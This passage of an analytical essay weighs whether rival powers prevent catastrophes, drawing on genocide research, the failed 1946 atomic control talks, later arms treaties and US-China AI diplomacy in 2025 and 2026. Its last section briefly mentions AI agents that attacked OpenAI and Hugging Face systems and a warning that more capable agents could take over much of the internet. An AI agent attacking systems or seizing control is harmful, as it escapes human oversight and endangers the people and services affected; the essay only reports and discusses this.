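| A high level of upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.7 |

For trade and upheaval, the figures compare a country a quarter of the way up the range with one three quarters of the way up. With none of the six conditions, a country in upheaval had a 2.8% chance of genocide or politicide. Autocracy alone raised that to about 9%, and autocracy combined with an earlier genocide raised it to about 25%. With all six conditions, the chance was 90%.

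The model correctly identified 26 of the 35 cases that led to mass killing and 66 of the 91 that did not. Only about half of its 51 warnings were therefore right, even though Harff had used these same cases to build it. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that the model gave no usable forecast without adjustment. After adjusting it, he questioned two of its warning signs, an earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the ruling elite. Uzonyi and Asal (2019), in *Discrimination, Genocide, and Politicide*, object to treating genocide and politicide together, because they found that ethnic discrimination increased the likelihood of genocide but not of politicide.

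Harff's result on trade gives some reason to hope that outsiders can restrain a government. Leaders who depend on other countries may expect to lose more if they commit mass murder. But trade may also be a sign of something else, such as a government that already respects the law. Harff also tested membership of international organisations and found no statistically significant effect. Neither measure is about rivalry, and a country can trade a great deal with friends.

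In *Interstate rivalry, genocide, and politicide*, Uzonyi (2018) examined every country in every year from 1955 to 2011 and found that states with a foreign rival were more likely to commit genocide or politicide than other states. He argues that a government expecting a foreign attack is readier to use extreme violence against dissent at home, and that rivalry makes wars more likely, which in turn make mass killing more likely. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the blocking claim were true. Countries in violent regions may simply have both more rivals and more massacres, so the correlation does not prove that rivalry causes the killing. But any cases where rivals prevented mass murder were too few to outweigh those where rivalry accompanied it.

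An armed opponent inside the country may be better protection. An earlier paper, *Civil War Victory and the Onset of Genocide and Politicide* (Uzonyi, 2015), argues that mass killing is more likely after a civil war with a clear winner than after one that ends in a negotiated settlement, because the winner no longer fears armed resistance. That fits Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge had completely defeated the previous government. It also supports the part of the blocking claim that concerns power, which is that people are in more danger when nobody can fight back.

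### How many people have to take part

In *Final solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino (2001) compared eight cases of mass killing: the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Armenia, Nazi Germany, Rwanda, Guatemala and Afghanistan. He found that the impetus usually came from a small group of political or military leaders, who saw killing as a way to deal with a threat or achieve an important goal. The rest of society often gave them no active support. If he is right, a mass killing can start with the agreement of very few people.

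Leader Maynard thinks society matters more, because mass killing generally needs the support or acquiescence of large parts of a population for months or years. Governments do use threats, but he says only a small minority of killers seem to have acted reluctantly because they would have been killed for refusing orders. An extract from Daniel Goldhagen's book, published by PBS as *Worse Than War*, similarly points out that the German perpetrators had friends, went to church and talked about their work, so they could think about what they were doing.

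Rwanda is the best-measured case. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) reviewed claims about how many Rwandans took part, which ranged from tens of thousands to three million. The highest figure would have made almost every Hutu adult a perpetrator. Straus estimated that there were between 175,000 and 210,000 perpetrators.

*Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) later used records from the *gacaca* courts, the community courts that tried most suspects. It estimates that between 847,000 and 888,000 people took part, but that the courts found only about 230,000 guilty of violence. Most of the others had looted or destroyed property. The courts relied heavily on neighbours' testimony and worked under the government that had won the war, so some verdicts were probably wrong, but the figure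 for violence is close to Straus's.

If there were about three million Hutu adults, roughly one in thirteen committed violence, and more than a quarter took part in some way. Most people did not kill, as Valentino says, but the leaders still needed hundreds of thousands of helpers and many more people who did not get in the way. There were two to four deaths for each person guilty of violence. At that rate, killing half of humanity would take one to two billion killers. Killing through forced labour and hunger takes fewer people, as the Congo showed, but even Leopold needed an army, a need that automated weapons could remove.

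The leaders also need not agree with one another. According to van der Maat, about 40% of episodes of mass violence took place in areas the government securely controlled, where it was not fighting guerrillas. He argues that many of these killings were meant to win a power struggle within the government. A dictator who attacks a powerful colleague directly may provoke a coup. If he instead orders the massacre of an unpopular group, local officials and security forces have to help or openly refuse. He learns who is loyal, rewards those who take part and weakens his rival's supporters, and can then remove the rival. Van der Maat found that between 1950 and 2004, mass violence of this kind was closely associated with purges. He attributes eight to eleven million deaths since 1945 to such violence, compared with fewer than four million battle deaths in wars between states.

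Van der Maat argues that disagreement within an elite can motivate mass killing, and that the killing can then produce agreement. This suggests that a divided elite is not a reliable safeguard. However, his evidence concerns rivals within one government, whom a dictator can force to take sides in a way he cannot force the government of another great power.

Both Valentino and van der Maat treat mass killing as a means to a political end. Stanton doubts that this explains the Holocaust, because Jews were no threat to Germany except in Hitler's fantasies. Leader Maynard takes a middle position, arguing that leaders usually justify mass killing by familiar concerns such as security and war, but that ideology determines whom they see as a threat. If he is right, it is only partly reassuring that the owners of automated armies would have little to gain by killing everyone else, because they might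 still see harmless people as a threat.

### How often outsiders stop the killing

Scholars long paid little attention to how genocides end, according to the SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*. A study of the largest cases, *How very massive atrocities end*, sorts them by outcome. In 37%, the killers carried out the violence to its intended conclusion. In 26%, they were driven from power by force. In the other 37%, they switched to a strategy without mass atrocities against civilians.

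Armed foreign intervention was the main reason the killing ended in only four cases, and a neutral peacekeeping mission was the main reason in none. In *New Dataset and Typology*, a summary of the study, Conley counts eleven atrocities that ended because foreign or domestic forces defeated the killers. If those eleven make up 26% of the cases, there were 43 in all, and foreign armies ended about 9% of them. Bellamy (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *When states go bad*, a survey of mass killing by states since 1945. Around half of the cases ended only when the killers decided to stop, and Bellamy calls it a misconception that foreign military intervention is one of the main ways such killing ends.

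The worked example at the start assumed a 30% chance that any one rival would block an attempt. If four foreign powers had each had an independent chance to stop each of the 43 atrocities, the overall rate of 9% would imply a chance of only about 2.4% per power. Even the successful interventions came after many people had died. But this comparison is biased against the blocking claim in one way, because the study includes only atrocities that became very large. It leaves out any ruler who held back for fear of invasion or whom a neighbour stopped early.

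Foreign governments can also help without sending troops. The study found that they often encouraged or supported the policy changes that ended mass killing. Conley thinks this gives them a chance to make atrocities more damaging, politically and financially, to those responsible, strengthen more moderate leaders and support mediation. Such pressure eventually worked in the Congo, but Leopold ruled the colony for 23 years before Belgium took it from him.

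Foreign forces that drove the killers out usually had their own interests at stake. Harff's list of cases since 1955 includes at least four such interventions. The table uses her dates and death tolls.

| Killing | Months it lasted | Deaths | Who intervened | Their own stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), 1971 | 9 | 1–3 million | India | Millions of refugees, then Pakistani air raids |
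| Uganda, 1972–79 | 86 | 50,000–400,000 | Tanzania | A Ugandan invasion |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 45 | 1.9–3.5 million | Vietnam | Massacres in its border villages |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 7 | 10,000 | NATO | Refugees and instability in Europe |

India, Tanzania and Vietnam each intervened against a neighbour that had attacked them or sent refugees across their borders. The intervention in Kosovo came closest to being humanitarian. Van der Maat notes that the memory of Rwanda influenced the American decision to act in Kosovo.

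The pattern was similar in the Second World War. Germany's enemies ended the Holocaust by destroying the Nazi state in 1945, after it had murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. They had gone to war because Germany had attacked them or countries they had promised to defend, or because it threatened to dominate Europe. None had done so to stop the murder of Jews, most of which took place after the war began.

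This supports the blocking claim more than the 9% figure suggests, because killing more than half of humanity would mean attacking other countries. We can learn much less from the record about whether those countries would win. India, Tanzania and Vietnam each invaded a neighbour that their army could defeat and that had no nuclear weapons. China had nuclear weapons during most of the Cultural Revolution, when, by Harff's estimate, the government and its supporters killed between 400,000 and 850,000 people. The Soviet Union, then China's bitter enemy, did not try to stop the killing.

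## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945 to 1949

Atomic war threatened governments' own people, so rival powers had a much better reason to act together than they had when they failed to stop massacres in other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed abolishing atomic weapons from 1945, when only the United States had any and it had very few, but they failed to agree.

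In 1944, before the first atomic bomb was built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that the Americans tell the Soviet Union about their project and start talks on controlling it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study what followed for lessons about later technologies. They point out that the plans for international control went much further than anything else governments were seriously discussing, including the United Nations Charter. The Second World War had just ended, and many people thought ordinary politics had failed.

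In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up an atomic energy commission. This surprised the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, according to *Negotiating International Control*, an official history by the US Department of Energy. But the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. They had a veto there, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

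### A plan to own the uranium

Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee gave the job to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as their physicist. In about seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

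The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection, and concluded that inspection alone could not work. Much of the work of producing atomic power is also needed to make a bomb, so a government that had promised to produce only power could switch to bombs with little warning. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work. Barnard and colleagues called national rivalries "the heart of the difficulty". Even an honest government might start a secret programme because it suspected its neighbours of having one.

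They therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States could still run safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any government caught mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

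The scheme depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. People then also thought good ore was rare. Barnard and colleagues remarked that control would be far harder if someone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Bostrom imagines a similar discovery in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have them all. Acheson's committee stressed that the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the outset and could release its secrets in stages. The committee estimated that the first release might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

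Some of this was wrong. The consultants thought the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is technically impossible. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common, which made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

### What Baruch changed

On 17 March 1946, the day Byrnes received the report, President Truman asked Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, did not want to be a messenger for somebody else's plan, and he announced his own version on 14 June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a counter-proposal five days later.

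| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The UN authority owns them | Private companies run them under supervision | No international ownership |
| Punishing violators | Left open | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack | Each state applies its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto over punishment | The veto applies to all atomic matters |
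| American bombs | Given up at some later stage | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking for information on both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could withdraw after the first stage, having learned a great deal and given up very little.

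Public debate was mostly about the other veto, the one over punishing violators in the Security Council, which mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real penalty would be the threat of war, and other states could make that threat without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told Americans that abolishing this veto was essential, and he could not easily back down.

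Gromyko's plan favoured the Soviet Union. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before governments worked out how to check that nobody else was making any. Historians believe the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda, perhaps also hoping to learn more about the American programme.

### Deadlock, and a Soviet bomb

Neither side changed its position in the following six months. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides privately that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention was enough to defeat it. Talks dragged on, but according to the LessWrong post *You need to know about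 the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the last chance for a central authority. The United Nations formally dissolved the commission in 1952.

The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on bombs throughout this period. The United States had fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

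The mistake counts against the blocking claim. No state has had a better opportunity to block a rival than the United States did in those years, and Groves tried. He organised a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of output. But he underestimated what Soviet engineers could do with poorer ore. Because he kept the buying secret, other officials could not challenge the forecast he based on it.

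A rough calculation would have cast doubt on that forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out that the Soviet economy's annual output was about 14 times the cost of the American project. Spread over four years, a project of the same cost would have taken less than 2% of Soviet output each year. Preventing a rival from acquiring a weapon is a different task from stopping a mass killing, but both require someone to notice in time.

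### Why the talks failed

The United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of reasons to mistrust each other. In early 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and the American diplomat George Kennan sent Washington a telegram arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Truman had offended the Soviets by cutting off wartime aid. People usually blame this mistrust for the failure to reach an agreement. But governments that trusted each other completely would hardly have needed a treaty with checks, so mistrust does not explain why these two could find no checks that satisfied both.

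The trouble with inspection goes deeper. Let $a$ be the least access to Soviet territory that would convince the Americans there were no hidden bombs, and $c$ the most access the Soviet government could allow without feeling exposed to attack. An agreement is possible only if

$$a \le c.$$

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any system could have met this condition in 1946. Inspections thorough enough to find a secret bomb factory would also have revealed a great deal about where to bomb ordinary factories. Goodwill would not have removed that danger, but a way to monitor factories from outside might have.

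Later history fits this explanation well. In 1963 the two governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because each could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Satellites later let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory, and in 1972 the two powers signed their first limits on strategic missiles. Congress published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* as American diplomats prepared for the next round of arms talks, in the hope that the diplomats could learn from the earlier failure.

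The American monopoly was another obstacle, because the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had only its secrets. American officials also thought they needed the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe after most of their own soldiers had gone home. But the monopoly does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because its end in 1949 did not make agreement easier. Truman instead decided to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952. The first limits on missiles came only after the two arsenals had become roughly equal, so the imbalance probably did matter, but removing it was not enough.

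Domestic politics made the American offer worse. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted the choice. The atomic scientists, who were the strongest supporters of international control, spent much of 1946 fighting over whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe note that some officials supported international control more strongly when they were about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for it just before he retired, perhaps because he had little to lose.

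Stalin may never have meant to agree, in which case none of this would matter much. By August 1945, seven months before the Acheson-Lilienthal report, he had committed himself to building a bomb. He opposed foreign inspectors and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and from then on both governments were negotiating mainly for publicity.

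Some evidence points the other way. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original report and immediately rejected only Baruch's version. Historians also know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the original report would have put Soviet uranium mines under foreign ownership, and it is hard to imagine Stalin accepting that. With a gentler negotiator than Baruch, the talks would probably have lasted longer, but the Soviets would still have refused.

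Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several obstacles might have been enough to cause it. The obstacles were connected, so progress on one might have eased others, but fixing only the veto or only the choice of negotiator would have achieved little.

Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the attempt failed, but he also blamed his own government for leaving the matter to United Nations committees instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. By then he had given up on the talks, and in 1947 he had asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from them.

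### The nation or humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, saw the failure of 1946 as part of a pattern. His work builds on *securitisation theory*, which holds that something becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority declares it a threat to survival and an audience accepts that extraordinary measures are justified. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay that draws on Sears, gives an example. Nobody expects a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its pollution kills ten people a year across the border, but if a missile from the neighbour kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option.

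*Macrosecuritization* means getting states to treat a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and to act on it together. Sears says it fails when someone with a good claim to be heard describes such a danger and offers a remedy, but states do too little to remove the danger.

In his account, great powers facing a shared danger can see it as a threat to humanity or as a threat to the nation. Those that see a threat to humanity regard the bomb as the enemy and favor restraint on all sides, while those that see a threat to the nation regard the other country as the enemy and want more bombs than it has. No world authority can settle the matter for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus or remain rivals.

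The abstract of Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three conditions that influence which view wins: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the groups trying to persuade each government, and what leaders believe about threats. All three favoured the national view in 1946. The balance was about to shift, since the American monopoly could not last. Groves and the armed forces had more influence than the scientists. Truman and Stalin each seem to have feared the other's government more than they feared the bomb.

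Sears studied in detail the history of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. He looked more briefly at nuclear proliferation, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four of the ten cases as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons. In the serious failures, the national view had prevailed.

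This is useful evidence that rivals sometimes act together, but it is hard to know how much the theory explains. Inferring from an arms race that leaders took the national view, and then using that view to explain the arms race, is circular. A good test would classify leaders' views from what they said before the outcome was known. The ten cases also cover only about six subjects, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Counting nuclear winter as a success seems generous, because the end of the Cold War explains the later cuts in nuclear arsenals at least as well as fear of nuclear winter does.

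In a simple word count, *Against Aschenbrenner* finds that "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay urging the United States to win the race to superintelligence. The count shows that Aschenbrenner takes the national security view, but it cannot show that governments share it.

In another paper, Sears asked which of eight leading states could each, on its own, threaten humanity's existence through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He named only China, Russia and the United States. If he was right, a consensus would need far fewer governments than a treaty with 193 signatures, but any of the three could wreck it.

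### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposes that governments make humanity's survival the central aim of security policy, because policies designed to protect nations may make the danger to humanity worse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but worry about who would carry it out. Governments have often invoked security to justify emergency powers, and those powers could become permanent if the threat is a risk to humanity, which, unlike an approaching army, may never go away. They also point out that powerful states have a long record of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. They fear that a global security elite might in practice protect the existing hierarchy while claiming to protect humanity.

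Baruch told the United Nations that his plan for international control of atomic energy was "the last, best hope of earth". The plan would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs for an unspecified number of years, while a body with an American-leaning majority inspected everyone else. Many of its supporters were sincere, but the Soviet government saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

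Even if the objection holds, a shared danger may be real and states may need to act on it. The objection is mainly a reason to look at what a plan requires of those who propose it. The plan by Barnard and colleagues does better than Baruch's by that standard, because it would have spread the plants among countries and eventually taken the bombs away from the Americans.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, accepts much of Sears's argument but thinks the contrast between nation and humanity is partly false, because a nuclear war that ended civilisation would destroy the nations too. Lewis-Jones argues that states will protect humanity only if they see this as part of their national security, and recommends "common security", in which rivals seek safety with each other instead of against each other. This seems more practical than hoping leaders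 will put humanity first. But it doesn't remove the difficulty of 1946, because a leader can believe that everyone would be safer without bombs and still refuse to be the first to go without.

### How the bomb became hard to give up

In 1947, abolishing nuclear weapons would have meant dismantling fewer than 20 bombs. By 1959 there were more than 10,000, and the United States and the Soviet Union had built their military plans around them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines how such a dangerous technology gets adopted and then becomes so hard to remove. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons.

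The *Collingridge dilemma* is that a new technology is easiest to control while it is new, when people still disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, companies and alliances depend on it. In 1946 some leading scientists thought the bomb threatened civilisation, Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

The other reason is that nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer while making the next one much worse. Suppose that without them the great powers would fight a war every 50 years on average and kill 3% of humanity each time, as the Second World War did, and that with them they would fight one every thousand years on average and kill 60%. The average death rate is the same in both cases, 0.06% of humanity a year. But a president who serves for eight years has about a 15% chance of facing a conventional war in the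 first case and less than a 1% chance of facing a nuclear war in the second. Over 500 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 39%.

Each generation of leaders can therefore make a choice that is reasonable for itself but passes a terrible risk to later ones. The paper calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", because people pay too little attention to rare disasters. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They tend to regard it as distant and beyond their control.

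Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also find that policy makers tend to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as permanent features of the world. Walker (2020) wants governments to admit openly how deeply nuclear weapons have become embedded, so that they can no longer hide behind vague promises to disarm one day.

According to the lock-in article, the same could happen if countries sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying would limit warming each year, but temperatures could soar if a war or pandemic interrupted it. AI is a less certain case. If developers could make it safe once and for all, the danger would pass. If they had to solve the problem again for every new system, the risk in any one year might look small enough to accept, and companies would always be tempted to build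 another.

The argument is persuasive about why arsenals survive, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can ever reverse the process. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, though each has kept thousands, enough for the war in the famine study described earlier.

### Three agreements that went further

Cold War rivals did make some agreements against shared dangers. Comparing those agreements with the failure of 1946 helps show which conditions matter for reaching agreement.

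| | Atomic control, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states had to give up | A weapon that might decide a war | For most, a bomb they did not have | A weapon of doubtful military use | Chemicals that industry could replace |
| Could others detect cheating? | Only through very intrusive inspection | Often, through inspection of declared nuclear sites | Hardly at all | Yes, from trade figures and air samples |
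| Whose consent mattered most | The United States and the Soviet Union | Both superpowers, and states able to build a bomb | The United States and the Soviet Union | A few producing countries at first, then nearly all |
| Result | No agreement | Nine nuclear-armed states today | Wide membership, but a huge secret violation | The chemicals almost eliminated |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of germ weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, which suggests that the United States gave up little it wanted by signing. The convention has no inspection system. After signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed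 at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

Agreement on a text is not enough to make the Biological Weapons Convention a success. The convention did establish that biological weapons were shameful, and few states are thought to have them now. But for nearly twenty years under the convention, the Soviet Union kept building them while the United States mistakenly believed that the matter was largely settled. Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 that a ban resting on good faith alone would break down.

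The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example of rivals working together. Five states kept their bombs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the rest promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker successor to the authority proposed in 1946. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Some countries used peaceful nuclear assistance to help build weapons, as Barnard and colleagues would have expected.

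The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers and neither had to give up any warheads. Hobson and Corry's complaint also applies to this treaty, because it made the world safer partly by preserving a hierarchy.

The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica only two years before the treaty was signed. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, was already working on substitutes and eventually supported controls. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to switch. When somebody in eastern China began making a banned chemical again in the 2010s, scientists in other countries detected it in the air, and emissions fell after the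 discovery became public.

None of the agreements that worked required a great power to surrender a weapon it thought it needed. This suggests another reading of Sears's results, in which leaders may have seen a danger as a threat to humanity when that meant giving up little, and otherwise as a matter of national security. If so, the way they described the danger reflected their willingness to agree more than it caused it. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of what leaders had to give up, verification and military value, especially as the ozone agreement had every advantage and atomic control had none. But they give little reason to expect eloquent appeals on humanity's behalf to succeed when all the other conditions are bad.

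### Nobody had to agree to the arms race

The failure of 1946 is good evidence for the prevention claim. Avoiding the arms race would have required both the United States and the Soviet Union to agree. Each then decided on its own to build its arsenal, partly out of fear of the other, as the racing claim predicts. The largest war modeled in the famine study used 4,400 weapons against cities, more than 200 times as many as existed in 1947. An agreement would have made such a war impossible for as long as it held.

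An agreement on international control might not have lasted. A government that secretly kept a few bombs in a disarmed world would have had a great advantage, and without nuclear deterrence the great powers might have fought another conventional war. The arsenals built instead have not killed most of humanity. The failed talks therefore show how rivalry produced the means of a catastrophe, but not how likely anyone was to use them.

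The failed negotiations also don't support the claim that an AI catastrophe would require elites or governments to agree beforehand. Truman and Stalin failed to agree to do without atomic weapons, which cannot show that rulers must agree before using them.

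## The United States and China on advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

The United States and China are competing over advanced AI, and neither government has proposed AI controls as ambitious as the Baruch Plan was for nuclear technology. They have agreed on smaller steps. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement set up no inspections and required neither country to change its forces.

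Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That July, his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Three days later, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels for talks would achieve. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was getting ahead.

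At the second meeting, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

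The warning channel resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the warning channel. A government also can't pass on a warning about an incident that the company involved hasn't noticed, as with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

Before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of robust regulation" but that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC,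 acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But Xi also urged countries to use AI more widely, and neither leader offered to slow its development.

They did extend the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This could prevent some accidents, but it covers only "major" operations. A skirmish between automated drones on a disputed border might not count, and it could escalate. The promise is also hard to check, since an outside observer can't tell whether a drone waited for a person's approval.

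The dispute over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The agreements so far cover how to use AI in war and talk about accidents, but neither government has accepted any limit on how capable its AI may become.

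### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also thinks a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that an extra year or two would let researchers study these problems in models that are now capable enough to show them.

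His plan has three steps, each requiring more agreement than the last. First, a single company can give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries can agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because competition law may forbid some of these agreements. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that coordination.

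In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed principles for American legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety but also keep its export controls on chips.

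China may not match these waits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If Chinese companies did not wait too, two 90-day waits could use up most of a lead that size, although American companies would presumably continue some research during them.

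Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the danger but argues that the democratic coalition he proposes is too narrow to deal with it. It proposes that the United Nations work on ways to verify restrictions on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in export controls that hold back Chinese companies, which is a reason to examine his arguments carefully but does not refute them.

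### When a state would choose to pause

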